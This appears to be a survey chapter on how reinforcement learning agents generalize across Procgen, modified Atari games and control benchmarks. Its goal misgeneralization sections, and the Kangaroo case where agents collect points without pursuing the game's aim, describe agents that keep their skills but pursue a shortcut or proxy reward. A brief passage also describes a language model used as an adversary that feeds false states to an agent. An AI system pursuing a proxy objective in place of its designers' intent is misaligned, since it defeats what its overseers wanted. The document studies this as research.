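An agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, a smaller, three-layer network also had a small gap between its scores on training and new levels, 1.7 percentage points, but partly because its training score had dropped from 99% to 89%. It solved 88% of new levels, while IMPALA solved 98%, a difference that is barely visible from the two networks' gaps alone.

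The number of training levels needed to close the gap depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only nearby cells, training on 1,000 mazes left a gap of 24 points, and closing it took 128,000 mazes. Cobbe and colleagues also narrowed the gap in CoinRun without adding levels, for example by covering random patches of the picture with coloured blocks during training. Making the agent's behaviour more random during training helped more than any of these methods. This fits what Ghosh and colleagues later argued, that an agent unsure which environment it is in should sometimes randomize its actions.

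*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes CoinRun. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. In Heist, the player needs coloured keys to open the locks around a gem, and in Miner, a robot digs for diamonds among falling boulders. In every game, the agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel image and chooses from 15 actions. The generators vary the layout, the artwork, and the positions of objects and enemies. To test generalization, the paper recommends training on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy setting, or on 500 levels for typically 200 million steps in the hard one, and then testing the agent on levels from the generator's full range.

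The Procgen experiments used training sets of 100 to 100,000 hard levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels raised even the training score. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to a natural curriculum, in which the agent learns skills on some levels that help it with others.

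"Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning" describes an experiment that followed the older Atari practice of presenting levels in one fixed order, with failure ending the episode. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, and their rising scores looked like progress. Tests on levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

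### What kind of generalization this is

The training and test levels come from the same generator with the same settings, so CoinRun and Procgen measure in-distribution generalization. Procgen's mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. A new 25-by-25 maze is therefore still in-distribution, while a 40-by-40 maze would be out-of-distribution.

The test levels in these benchmarks come from the same distribution as the training levels, but researchers often describe them simply as new environments, which makes the benchmarks easy to mistake for OOD tests. In *Leveraging weights signals*, for example, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 20 CoinRun levels and scored them on 500 "never seen environments". The agents had indeed never seen those levels, but the same generator had produced them from other seeds.

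Because the training and test levels come from the same generator, Hoeffding's inequality can give an average-case guarantee, but only for levels from that generator. If an agent solves 97.77% of 10,000 new levels, none of them used for tuning, its true success rate is at least 96.5% with 95% confidence.

### Comparing with random play

A generalization gap means little if the agent plays no better than chance. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore measured a random-play baseline, which is the return of a policy that picks uniformly among the 15 actions, using the same levels and scoring code as for the trained agents.

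Keshari trained six PPO agents, using two network designs, on each of eight Procgen games in the easy setting. Each agent trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps and was tested on 100 held-out levels. PPO's network outputs a probability for each action. The agent can sample from these probabilities, as it does in training, or it can be greedy and always take the most probable action.

| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Greedy actions | Gap (sampled) |
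|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

The first three numeric columns show returns on held-out levels. In Miner, the same networks scored five times the baseline with sampled actions and about half the baseline with greedy ones. In FruitBot, greedy actions scored higher than sampled ones, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

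The collapse in Miner likely happens because a greedy agent repeats a failing move forever, while a random one eventually gets unstuck. Ghosh and colleagues saw the same thing in the clothing game, where the agent kept repeating its first wrong guess. Keshari did not isolate this cause, but tested another explanation. Several of the 15 actions do the same thing in some games, so the network may split its preference for one move among them, leaving a different move with the highest probability. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing did not solve the problem.

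Miner and Heist have almost the same gap, 1.55 and 1.54, but the Miner agents learned something that works on new levels. The Heist agents solved about 29% of new levels, less than the roughly 32% solved by random play. CoinRun has practically no gap because its agents collected the coin in about 57% of both training and test levels.

A score above random play can still be modest. Cobbe and colleagues set the bottom of Procgen's normalized scale by training agents with blanked-out observations. In Dodgeball, these blind agents reached a return of 1.5, higher than Keshari's sighted agents. In CoinRun, they reached 5 out of 10, so an agent that sees nothing can collect the coin in about half the levels.

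Keshari also read the evaluation code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their PPO-type agents. Nine of these inherit the sampling rule rather than setting it explicitly in the code that runs the evaluation. Six report a running average collected during training, which mixes results from several versions of the policy.

To interpret a published gap, a reader needs to know how the agent chose its actions and what random play would have scored. With greedy actions, the Heist gap shrinks from 1.54 to 0.71, which looks like better generalization, but the smaller gap is between two scores below chance. A smaller gap can also mislead in comparisons between methods. In Heist, one of Keshari's two network designs had a significantly smaller gap than the other after longer training, although neither clearly beat random play on new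 levels. None of this makes the published gaps wrong, and Keshari does not say that it does. The projects measured training and test levels in the same way, and sampling evaluates the policy that PPO trained.

The main limitation is that the agents trained for only eight million steps, about a third of the recommended 25 million. Keshari also left out the usual reward rescaling, so most of these agents are weaker than standard ones, and the low CoinRun score should not count against PPO in general. Keshari extended training on three games to 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel. The Heist agents then reached 6.94 on their 200 training levels, about twice the return of random play there. On held-out levels they scored only 3.00, against 3.15 for random play, so the longer training gave them no measurable advantage over random play on new levels. The original Procgen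 results for Heist also end near a held-out return of 2, by Keshari's reading of the published curve, so the result is probably not peculiar to this setup.

### Searching for the worst level

Even an agent that plays far better than random may fail on particular levels. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that find a goal in generated 3D mazes from a first-person view. On average, these agents matched human performance. Ruderman and colleagues then searched for layouts on which the agents did badly, rather than drawing more mazes at random, and found some in which the agents failed to find the goal at all.

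Many of these mazes were surprisingly simple. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, report that random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high failure probability, and that the mazes the search found stayed hard even after many walls were removed. Other agents also failed on these mazes, including some with very different network designs. This suggests that the cause is something the agents shared, perhaps the mix of training mazes, rather than a quirk of one network.

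An agent can have a high average success rate and still have such failures. Suppose an agent always fails on one maze in 100,000 and solves all the others. Its success rate is 99.999%, and a test on 10,000 random mazes has about a 90% chance of missing every maze it fails on. If the generator can produce the mazes it fails on, the failures are in-distribution. A maze with many walls removed may be outside what the generator can produce, in which case the search is testing OOD generalization.

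Neither the worst maze the search finds nor the lowest score on a benchmark guarantees anything about the true worst case. Kohli and colleagues warn that a weak search that finds no failures gives a false sense of security.

### Moving the coin

In all the CoinRun tests above, the coin stays at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 such levels, ten times as many as it took to close the generalization gap in the Procgen experiments. They then tested the agent with the coin in random places it could reach. The obstacles, the controls and the reward of 10 for the coin stayed the same, so only the distribution of starting states changed.

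The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Go right" and "go to the coin" had earned the same reward in every training level, just as "go left" and "go to the red door" did in the two-door example. The right-hand end was a shortcut, a cue that predicts reward in training but that the task does not depend on. Adding more ordinary levels could not have exposed this shortcut. Agents can also learn shortcuts in Atari games.

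Langosco and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure under such a change. In a capability failure, the agent loses its skill, so it dies or gets stuck. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skill but pursues something other than the reward it trained on. The return alone cannot distinguish them, since an agent that dies at the first obstacle and one that runs past the coin both score 0. The researchers therefore measured how often the agent died or got stuck in ordinary levels and, separately, how often it missed a moved coin and reached the end.

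Some moved coins lie directly in the agent's path, where it could hit them by accident, so they also worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. The trained agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour, though not much.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) placed the coin randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels. Just 2% was enough to make goal misgeneralization much rarer, and higher shares helped further. But a little variation is not always enough. In Maze, agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the training mazes had the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, agents kept using location as a cue until the region was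 quite large.

This remedy also requires the designer to notice which two cues coincide. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose a more general remedy, training to minimize worst-case regret.

### Which wrong goal?

The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the end wall, beside which the coin always lay, rather than just going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

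PPO also trains a second output, the critic, which predicts the return from the current state and guides the training of the policy. The policy had learned to move right regardless of the coin, but the critic had learned a different shortcut. Its predictions were highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and across 950 images they hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. Calling "go right" the agent's goal therefore summarises its behaviour and does not imply that the network contains a representation of that goal.

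Langosco and colleagues give a formal version of this idea. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the agent did in an episode. They compare two explanations of it. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward function *R*, and the other is that it was a "device" *d*, a fixed rule for reacting to each observation. With prior probabilities η over the reward functions and over the devices, the two explanations give τ the probabilities

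$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its test return is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its test trajectories. The researchers checked this definition on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of the goal-seeking explanation was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so the researchers diagnose goal misgeneralization in CoinRun by watching what the agent does.

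An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the shortcut matched the reward only imperfectly in training. In a variant of Heist, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

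Sometimes the training reward does not determine which behaviour is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow objects.

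## Atari games with changed rules

Researchers exposed the CoinRun shortcut by moving the coin, but the usual Atari tests include no such change. The Arcade Learning Environment, the most popular benchmark in reinforcement learning, emulates the Atari 2600, a 1977 home games console. Agents normally train and test on the same game, with the same levels and opponents, so there is no generalization gap to measure. An agent that has learned to play Pong can score the same as one that has learned a trick that works only against the game's built-in opponent. The console has switches for game mode and difficulty, but standard tests do not change them.

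The games' source code is closed, so researchers cannot rewrite the rules directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the console's memory while a game is running. Earlier work had identified what the memory cells store. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars and cells 33 to 43 control their movement. Setting the first group to zero turns every car black, and setting every cell in the second group to the same number makes the cars drive side by side. The first release contained 50 variations on 16 games. Many make the game easier, for example by stopping the cars in Freeway or by giving the submarine in Seaquest unlimited oxygen.

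### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down, and the first to reach 21 points wins. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. The built-in opponent constantly follows the ball, so its paddle's height is a good estimate of the ball's height.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents use this estimate. Their agents scored well, and importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most influence a network's choice, marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a competent player. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible without changing how it played, the agents could no longer even catch the ball.

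HackAtari's "lazy enemy" variant of Pong keeps the opponent's paddle visible but freezes it while the ball is travelling towards the agent. The paddle's position therefore no longer indicates the ball's height when the agent has to return the ball. PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong dropped from an average score of 16.0 on that game to −12.6 on the variant, roughly from winning 21–5 to losing 8–21. PPO agents trained on the variant reached 18.1, so the variant itself is not hard.

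### How maximizing reward selects a shortcut

A simplified agent shows how training can produce this result. Let *b* be the height of the ball and *e* the height of the opponent's paddle. The agent moves its own paddle to the height

$$h = w_b\,b + w_e\,e,$$

and training adjusts the two weights. The right rule is $w_b=1$, $w_e=0$. In ordinary Pong *e* is almost equal to *b*, so *h* is almost equal to $(w_b+w_e)\,b$, and the agent catches the ball whenever the two weights add up to 1.

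At first both weights are zero and the agent misses most balls. Both cues point to the right height during training, so increasing either weight moves the paddle closer to the ball and earns more reward. Training therefore increases both weights until they sum to 1, when the agent catches every ball. It then stops changing them, however the sum is split between them, because every split earns the maximum reward.

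How much the agent relies on the ball or the opponent's paddle depends on which cue the network picks up more readily. Suppose the opponent's paddle produces a signal twice as strong as the ball's, and each update changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its signal. The weight on the opponent's paddle then grows twice as fast, and each unit of that weight also moves the agent's paddle twice as far, so the opponent's paddle ends up with four times the ball's influence. The agent moves to $0.2\,b+0.8\,e$, where $b$ and $e$ are the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle. If the opponent's paddle then freezes 50 pixels below the ball, the agent stops 40 pixels too low and misses.

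In this example the correct rule and the shortcut earn equal reward, but a shortcut can also earn more. The ball in Atari Pong is small and flickers, so the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable cue. If so, an agent that tracks that paddle would return slightly more balls in training, and maximizing reward would favour the shortcut over the intended rule.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues solved this problem by removing the cue. They built agents called SCoBots, which make decisions in stages that a person can inspect. A SCoBot receives a list of objects with their positions, computes relations such as distance and speed, and uses a decision tree to choose an action based on them. When the researchers deleted the relation between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, the SCoBot had to rely on the ball, and it could play both the hidden-paddle and the lazy version. This fix required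 someone to know which relation to delete.

### Seventeen games

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the test to 17 games and several training algorithms. The agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. They then played the modified games with no further training. Their scores dropped substantially, even though most of the changes made the games simpler.

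The size of the drop depended on the agent. In Pong with the lazy enemy, PPO fell from 18 to −15, while IMPALA (which shares its name with the network that did best in CoinRun) fell only from 9 to 6. A developer who chose between them by training score would have picked PPO, the agent that relied more on the shortcut. Both agents trained on the same game with the same reward, which fits the simplified example, where the reward does not determine how much the agent relies on each cue.

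SCoBots, which work from a list of objects, lost about 20% of their performance, less than the agents that learn from pixels. They do not have to find the ball in a picture, and recolouring a car does not change the position recorded for it in the list. The comparison is somewhat unequal, though, because the lists in the original SCoBots experiments came from an existing extraction tool, so the agents did not have to learn to detect objects. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) kept the picture but masked everything except the relevant objects, which also made Atari agents more robust to new disturbances. Masking the background would presumably not remove the Pong shortcut, because the opponent's paddle is a relevant object.

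An agent can still play well by human standards after a large drop in score. IMPALA's average score on the modified games stayed above human level. Researchers usually compare Atari scores on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1. In the smaller 2024 experiments, random play scored −20.1 in lazy Pong and people scored −12.2. The PPO agents' −12.6 is 0.95 on that scale, so they played about as well as people despite the drop. The drop indicates that they relied on the paddle.

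Experiments in newer software gave the same result. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can change the rules in the code. HackAtari could not, for example, move the ladders in Kangaroo, because their positions are not in the console's memory. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games performed worse on most modifications, including ones that simplified the game or changed only the artwork.

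### The human comparison

For the 2025 study, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues also recruited 160 people and kept the results of 128, who played 15 of the games in original and modified form. Their scores did not drop the way the agents' did. In Pong, for instance, their average score rose from −15.2 to −12.2 when the opponent became lazy.

People knew a great deal that the agents did not, such as that balls travel in lines and that a player hits a ball by getting in its way. The study's sample instruction page also told them the aim of the game and how it had been modified. The agents had only pixels and points, and, as in the two-door example, they could not tell from these which of two matching cues mattered. People could also adjust after missing a ball or two, while the agents' networks no longer changed.

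This objection weakens the claim in the study's title, because comparing intelligence would require people and agents to have similar information, which they did not. It does not affect the evidence about what the agents learned, which comes from comparing the same agent before and after a change. The human scores have the more modest use of checking that a supposed simplification really is one.

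### What a lower score reveals

The step from "the agent fails on an easier version" to "the agent learned the wrong rule" has other weaknesses. The 2024 experiments, which used PPO agents trained for 10 million frames and at least three people per game, show several of them. They included a useful control, a second group of PPO agents trained directly on each variant:

| Variant | PPO, original game | Same agents, variant | PPO trained on variant | People, original | People, variant |
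|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars aligned | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, other maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Frostbite, ice stands still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Boxing, one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

The failure that looks most dramatic, in Kangaroo, can be explained by the game's reward without any misleading cue. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her captured joey while monkeys attack her. Removing the monkeys and falling coconuts makes the climb safe, but the agents' score dropped to zero. Punching monkeys earns points, so the change also removed a source of reward. PPO agents trained on the variant scored zero too, as did random play, probably because they never got far enough to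 earn anything. The agents trained on the original game had evidently not learned to reach the joey. They had been collecting the points that the game offered, and that reward differed from what a person would call the aim of the game.

People's scores also fell in one-armed Boxing, so the change does not simplify the game for them. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents had probably memorized routes through one maze. Memorizing routes is a poor way to navigate in general, but the agents had never had to navigate another maze.

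The Pong result is more convincing because the change affected only the suspected cue, and agents trained on the variant could play it. However, the original agents had rarely seen a frozen paddle beside a moving ball, so they may have failed because the picture was unfamiliar, not because they were following the paddle. The SCoBots experiment makes that explanation less likely, because deleting this one relation was enough to restore the agent's play. A more direct test would record the height at which the agent's paddle stops. An agent that follows the opponent should stop near the height of the frozen paddle, while one reacting only to the unfamiliar picture could stop anywhere.

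Few of the other variants isolate a single cue this well. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues warn that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, so scores from before and after the modification are hard to compare. They recommend reporting separate results for visual changes, changed dynamics, changed rewards and simplifications.

### Starting from an unfamiliar state

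An agent can also fail when the rules stay the same and only its starting point changes. Its return is a sum over the states it visits:

$$R(\pi)=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,r(s,\pi(s)),$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state *s* under the policy π, and $r(s,\pi(s))$ is the expected reward for the action it takes there. For a state that the policy never reaches from its usual start, $d_\pi(s)$ is zero. The policy could choose the worst possible action in that state without losing any return, so a perfect training score says nothing about it.

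Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) divided states into three kinds in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. On-policy states are those the agent normally visits. Off-policy states are those it could reach by acting differently. Unreachable states are valid, but no sequence of actions from the usual start leads to them. They called good performance in on-policy states "repetition" and described it as the weakest kind of generalization, although it is what ordinary testing measures.

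In one study, researchers rebuilt the Atari game Amidar, in which the player earns points by walking along the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They then tested a trained DQN agent from starting positions that differed slightly from the usual one. When one of the 88 line segments was already filled in, the agent was closer to completing the level, but its reward fell by a factor of about ten. Performance dropped most when a few segments were filled in or the player's starting location was moved. In these two conditions, the agent mostly stood still and often died without finishing a single segment. Agents trained from the start under these conditions scored 77% and 90% as much as the original agent did in the original game, so the new positions were playable.

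Training longer, until the reward levelled off, slightly reduced performance from the new positions. Starting each training episode with 50 random actions helped most and nearly doubled the reward in all the unreachable conditions. The random actions put the agent in states that its policy would have avoided, where bad choices then lowered its return.

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) tested agents from states that other successful agents had reached in the same, unmodified environment, whereas no real game of Amidar begins with a filled segment. The researchers trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four simulated robots and four algorithms. One agent controlled the robot for a while, then another took over, and the second agent failed if the robot fell over. To make sure the handover states were recoverable, the researchers took them from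 the higher-return half of the first agent's runs, and early enough in each run to leave time for the second agent.

On the Humanoid, a two-legged robot that is hard to balance, PPO agents failed in 3.9% of ordinary runs but in 81.6% of runs they took over from other PPO agents, which had been trained the same way and differed only in their random seeds. For SAC, the failure rate rose from 0.92% to 38.0%. Each agent had learned to balance in its own posture and often could not recover from another agent's. The four-legged Ant was much easier, with failure rates of about 2 to 10%. Training against disturbed observations did not reliably help. On the two-legged Walker2d, agents trained this way failed in 75 to 89% of the runs they took over, slightly more often than ordinary PPO agents.

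SAC agents also learn to predict their future return, and they predicted lower returns in states from which they went on to fail. On the Humanoid, in states taken from other SAC agents, the predictions averaged 103 before failures and 305 before successes. Both averages were well below the 590 that the agents predicted in their own familiar states, but the predictions varied so much that the two groups overlapped. Using them to detect failures would therefore have produced many false alarms or missed many failures. The DQN agent's predictions in Amidar were even less useful as a warning, since it consistently overestimated its return from unfamiliar states.

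Lan and colleagues reduced the failures by starting some training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in training, when its behaviour was different. This cut SAC's failure rate to less than a third in most settings without lowering its ordinary performance. The method needs a simulator that can return to any earlier state, which a physical robot cannot do.

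## Control benchmarks that change physics, sensors or appearance

In a simulated control task, the physics depends on a few numbers, such as a robot's mass and the friction in its joints. A researcher can change these numbers to choose how far a test departs from training. Editing an Atari game's memory rarely gives such fine control.

### Inside and outside the training range

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made an early systematic comparison of this kind. They used six tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making simulated robots walk, and built three versions of each. The deterministic version (D) keeps every parameter at its default. The random version (R) draws new values around the defaults for each episode, and the extreme version (E) draws them from just outside that range. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running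 robot, the values were:

| Parameter | Deterministic | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.90 | 0.70–1.10 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

The random version represents the environments from which a developer can collect training data, and the extreme version represents unusual environments encountered in deployment. In the extreme version, every parameter is out of range at once, so no test has a mix such as slippery joints and an ordinary torso.

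Packer and colleagues scored agents by success rate, which for HalfCheetah means the share of episodes in which it walks 20 metres. A heavier torso changes the energy the robot uses, and therefore its reward, but 20 metres is the same distance for any torso. They called the success rate after training and testing on R "interpolation". For "extrapolation", they combined three success rates, where for example $S_{DE}$ is the rate after training on D and testing on E:

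$$\text{extrapolation}=\sqrt[3]{S_{DR}\,S_{DE}\,S_{RE}}.$$

An algorithm that fails completely in any of the three conditions scores zero. In two of them, the agent trains in a single fixed environment, so the score mostly does not measure how an agent trained on a range of environments performs outside that range.

The comparison included two plain algorithms, PPO and A2C, a simpler relative that also trains a policy alongside a critic. It also included two methods designed for generalization. EPOpt trains on the tenth of episodes with the lowest returns, and RL² gives the network a memory that lasts across episodes, so that it can adapt to the environment it is in. Each ran on top of both plain algorithms, with 15,000 training episodes. The average success rates over the six tasks, in percent, were:

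| Algorithm | Trained and tested on D | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

The results of Packer and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the plain algorithms generalized better than the specialized ones. EPOpt with PPO beat plain PPO in both tests and had the best interpolation score, thanks to the three tasks with continuous actions. The other specialized combinations mostly failed to learn even the default task, so their scores provide little evidence about generalization. RL²'s poor results may be partly due to its memory network, since plain PPO with a similar network reached only 26.5% on the default task.

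The more durable result is that agents trained in varied environments, with no special mechanism for generalization, did fairly well within the training range and worse outside it. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO's success rate was 85.5% in the fixed environment, 39.7% for interpolation and 10.4% for extrapolation. The size of these drops depends on the benchmark's design, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the defaults would struggle in R and fail in E.

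*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) lets researchers change one variable at a time in a simulation where a three-fingered robot pushes, lifts and stacks blocks to fill a goal shape. The score is the fraction of the shape that the blocks fill. Each variable has two ranges that do not overlap, A for training and B for OOD tests. Blocks weigh 15 to 45 grams in A and 45 to 100 grams in B, and floor friction is 0.3 to 0.6 in A and 0.6 to 0.8 in B. If an agent trains entirely in A, a test that takes only the block's mass from B isolates the effect of mass. However, the two mass ranges meet at 45 grams, so the average score over B combines results for blocks barely heavier than those in training with results for blocks more than twice as heavy as any of them.

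Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents on four tasks, using PPO, SAC and TD3, another algorithm for continuous actions. They defined 12 tests for each task, of 200 episodes each. In the pushing task, agents that always trained in the same setup coped with new starting positions of the block but did poorly when the goal moved. They had probably learned to handle the new positions by pushing the block around a lot while exploring. Agents that trained with varied goals handled new goals well.

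A third group trained with all the variables changing in every episode and rarely learned anything useful, even after 100 million steps. Packer and colleagues' agents did learn, but only two or three parameters varied per task. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their third group needed more training, or that no single strategy works in every setting when the agent cannot observe which setting it is in. No agent in any group learned to stack two blocks. Scores on that task stayed below 0.5, roughly the score for putting the lower block in place and leaving the other one.

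### Cameras, lighting and noise

RL-ViGen (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tests agents that learn from images. It trains them with one visual appearance and one camera position, then tests them without further training on new colours, lighting, moving backgrounds, camera angles, road layouts or robot bodies. The scores are each task's ordinary return or success rate. Wibowo and colleagues compared them with training scores read off the published learning curves, so the drops in score below are approximate.

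In a set of robot-arm tasks, all seven methods had returns of 406 to 461 in training, but only 76 to 103 when the arm was replaced with two other models. The new arms look different and move differently in response to the same command, so the test cannot separate the two causes. Changing only the background affected the methods very unevenly. PIE-G, which was designed for visual changes, fell from 436 to 305, while DrQ-v2, which had the highest training return, fell from 461 to 48. On a legged robot, the hardest lighting and colour settings cut the return of CURL, the best method in training, from 832 to 80.

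*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 60 tasks in which a module called a disruptor can interfere with the agent or its environment. It can distort the state or reward that the agent observes, alter the agent's action before it reaches the motors, or change the environment itself, for example by adding wind or lengthening the robot's torso. Users choose how strong the disturbance is, how often it occurs, and whether it is random or adversarial, meaning chosen to harm the agent's performance.

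They also choose when the disturbance begins. In post-training evaluation, the agent trains without the disturbance and encounters it only in testing, so this is an OOD test. In-training evaluation includes the disturbance in both training and testing, which measures how well an algorithm learns under noise. If the disturbance keeps the same distribution throughout, any generalization is in-distribution. Gu and colleagues used in-training evaluation for the algorithms designed to be robust. They found, for instance, that one called RSC outperformed two others when a door's distance and the height of its handle varied together. This result does not show how RSC would handle a disturbance it had not trained with.

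For PPO on HalfCheetah there are post-training results. Without noise, its return was 5,751. The noise below is Gaussian with mean zero:

| Where the noise enters | Return at standard deviation 0.10 | Return at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, in the test only | 901 | 616 |
| Actions, in the test only | 3,790 | 3,072 |
| Rewards, in training only | 6,812 | 6,351 |

At the lower noise level, observation noise reduced PPO's return by 84% and action noise reduced it by 34%. This does not establish that PPO is more sensitive to sensor errors than to motor errors, because a standard deviation of 0.10 may be large for a joint angle and small for a motor command. The reward-noise row compares agents trained with different amounts of reward noise and then tested without noise. Both agents trained with reward noise did better than the one trained without it, but the gain was smaller with more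 noise, and ordinary variation between training runs might explain some of these differences.

One of the adversaries was a large language model. It received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state for the agent to act on. In a walking task, this reduced PPO's return more than random noise from the same range did. Similarly, Ruderman and colleagues found that a search exposed failures in their mazes that random tests missed.

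### Buildings the agent has never controlled

Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, moved from robots to heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They generated 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 each of six types, from single-family houses to medium-sized offices. Every five minutes the agent adjusts equipment such as fans and dampers. For a building with *Z* zones, its reward is

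$$r_t=-\frac1Z\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\big(T_z(t)-T_z^{\text{target}}(t)\big)^2-w_E\,\frac{E(t)}{\tau_E},$$

where $T_z$ is the temperature in zone *z* and *E* is the energy used per square metre. Dividing by $\tau_E$, a typical consumption for that type of building and climate, makes the energy term comparable between buildings. The weight $w_E$ is 0 if only comfort counts and 0.5 if energy counts as well.

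The score is the agent's return divided by that of a reactive controller, a set of fixed rules similar to those in many real buildings. Both returns are negative, so a score below 1 means the agent did better. The ratio can exaggerate small differences. For example, if energy use does not count and the controller stays 0.1°C from the target while the agent stays 0.3°C from it, the agent scores 9, though few occupants would notice the difference.

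PPO often performed worse than the rule-based controller even when the building did not change. Taboga and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of eight buildings per type, under four combinations of goals and in two seasons. In houses with a constant target temperature and no energy penalty, the median score was 0.09 in one season and 3.23 in the other. In retail stores, PPO outperformed the controller in only 2 of 64 comparisons. The controller had some advantage because its settings had been tuned on the test buildings.

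The benchmark has four generalization settings, which change the goal, the building's physics, the set of actuators or the type of building. Taboga and colleagues tested the physics setting on 100 held-out houses. Agents trained on the test house itself did best. An agent trained on many other houses did worse, and one that was also given facts such as floor area and year of construction closed part of the gap. Both multi-house agents controlled the temperature well in most houses but failed badly in a few. The held-out houses came from the same generator as the training houses, so this was an in-distribution test, as in Procgen.

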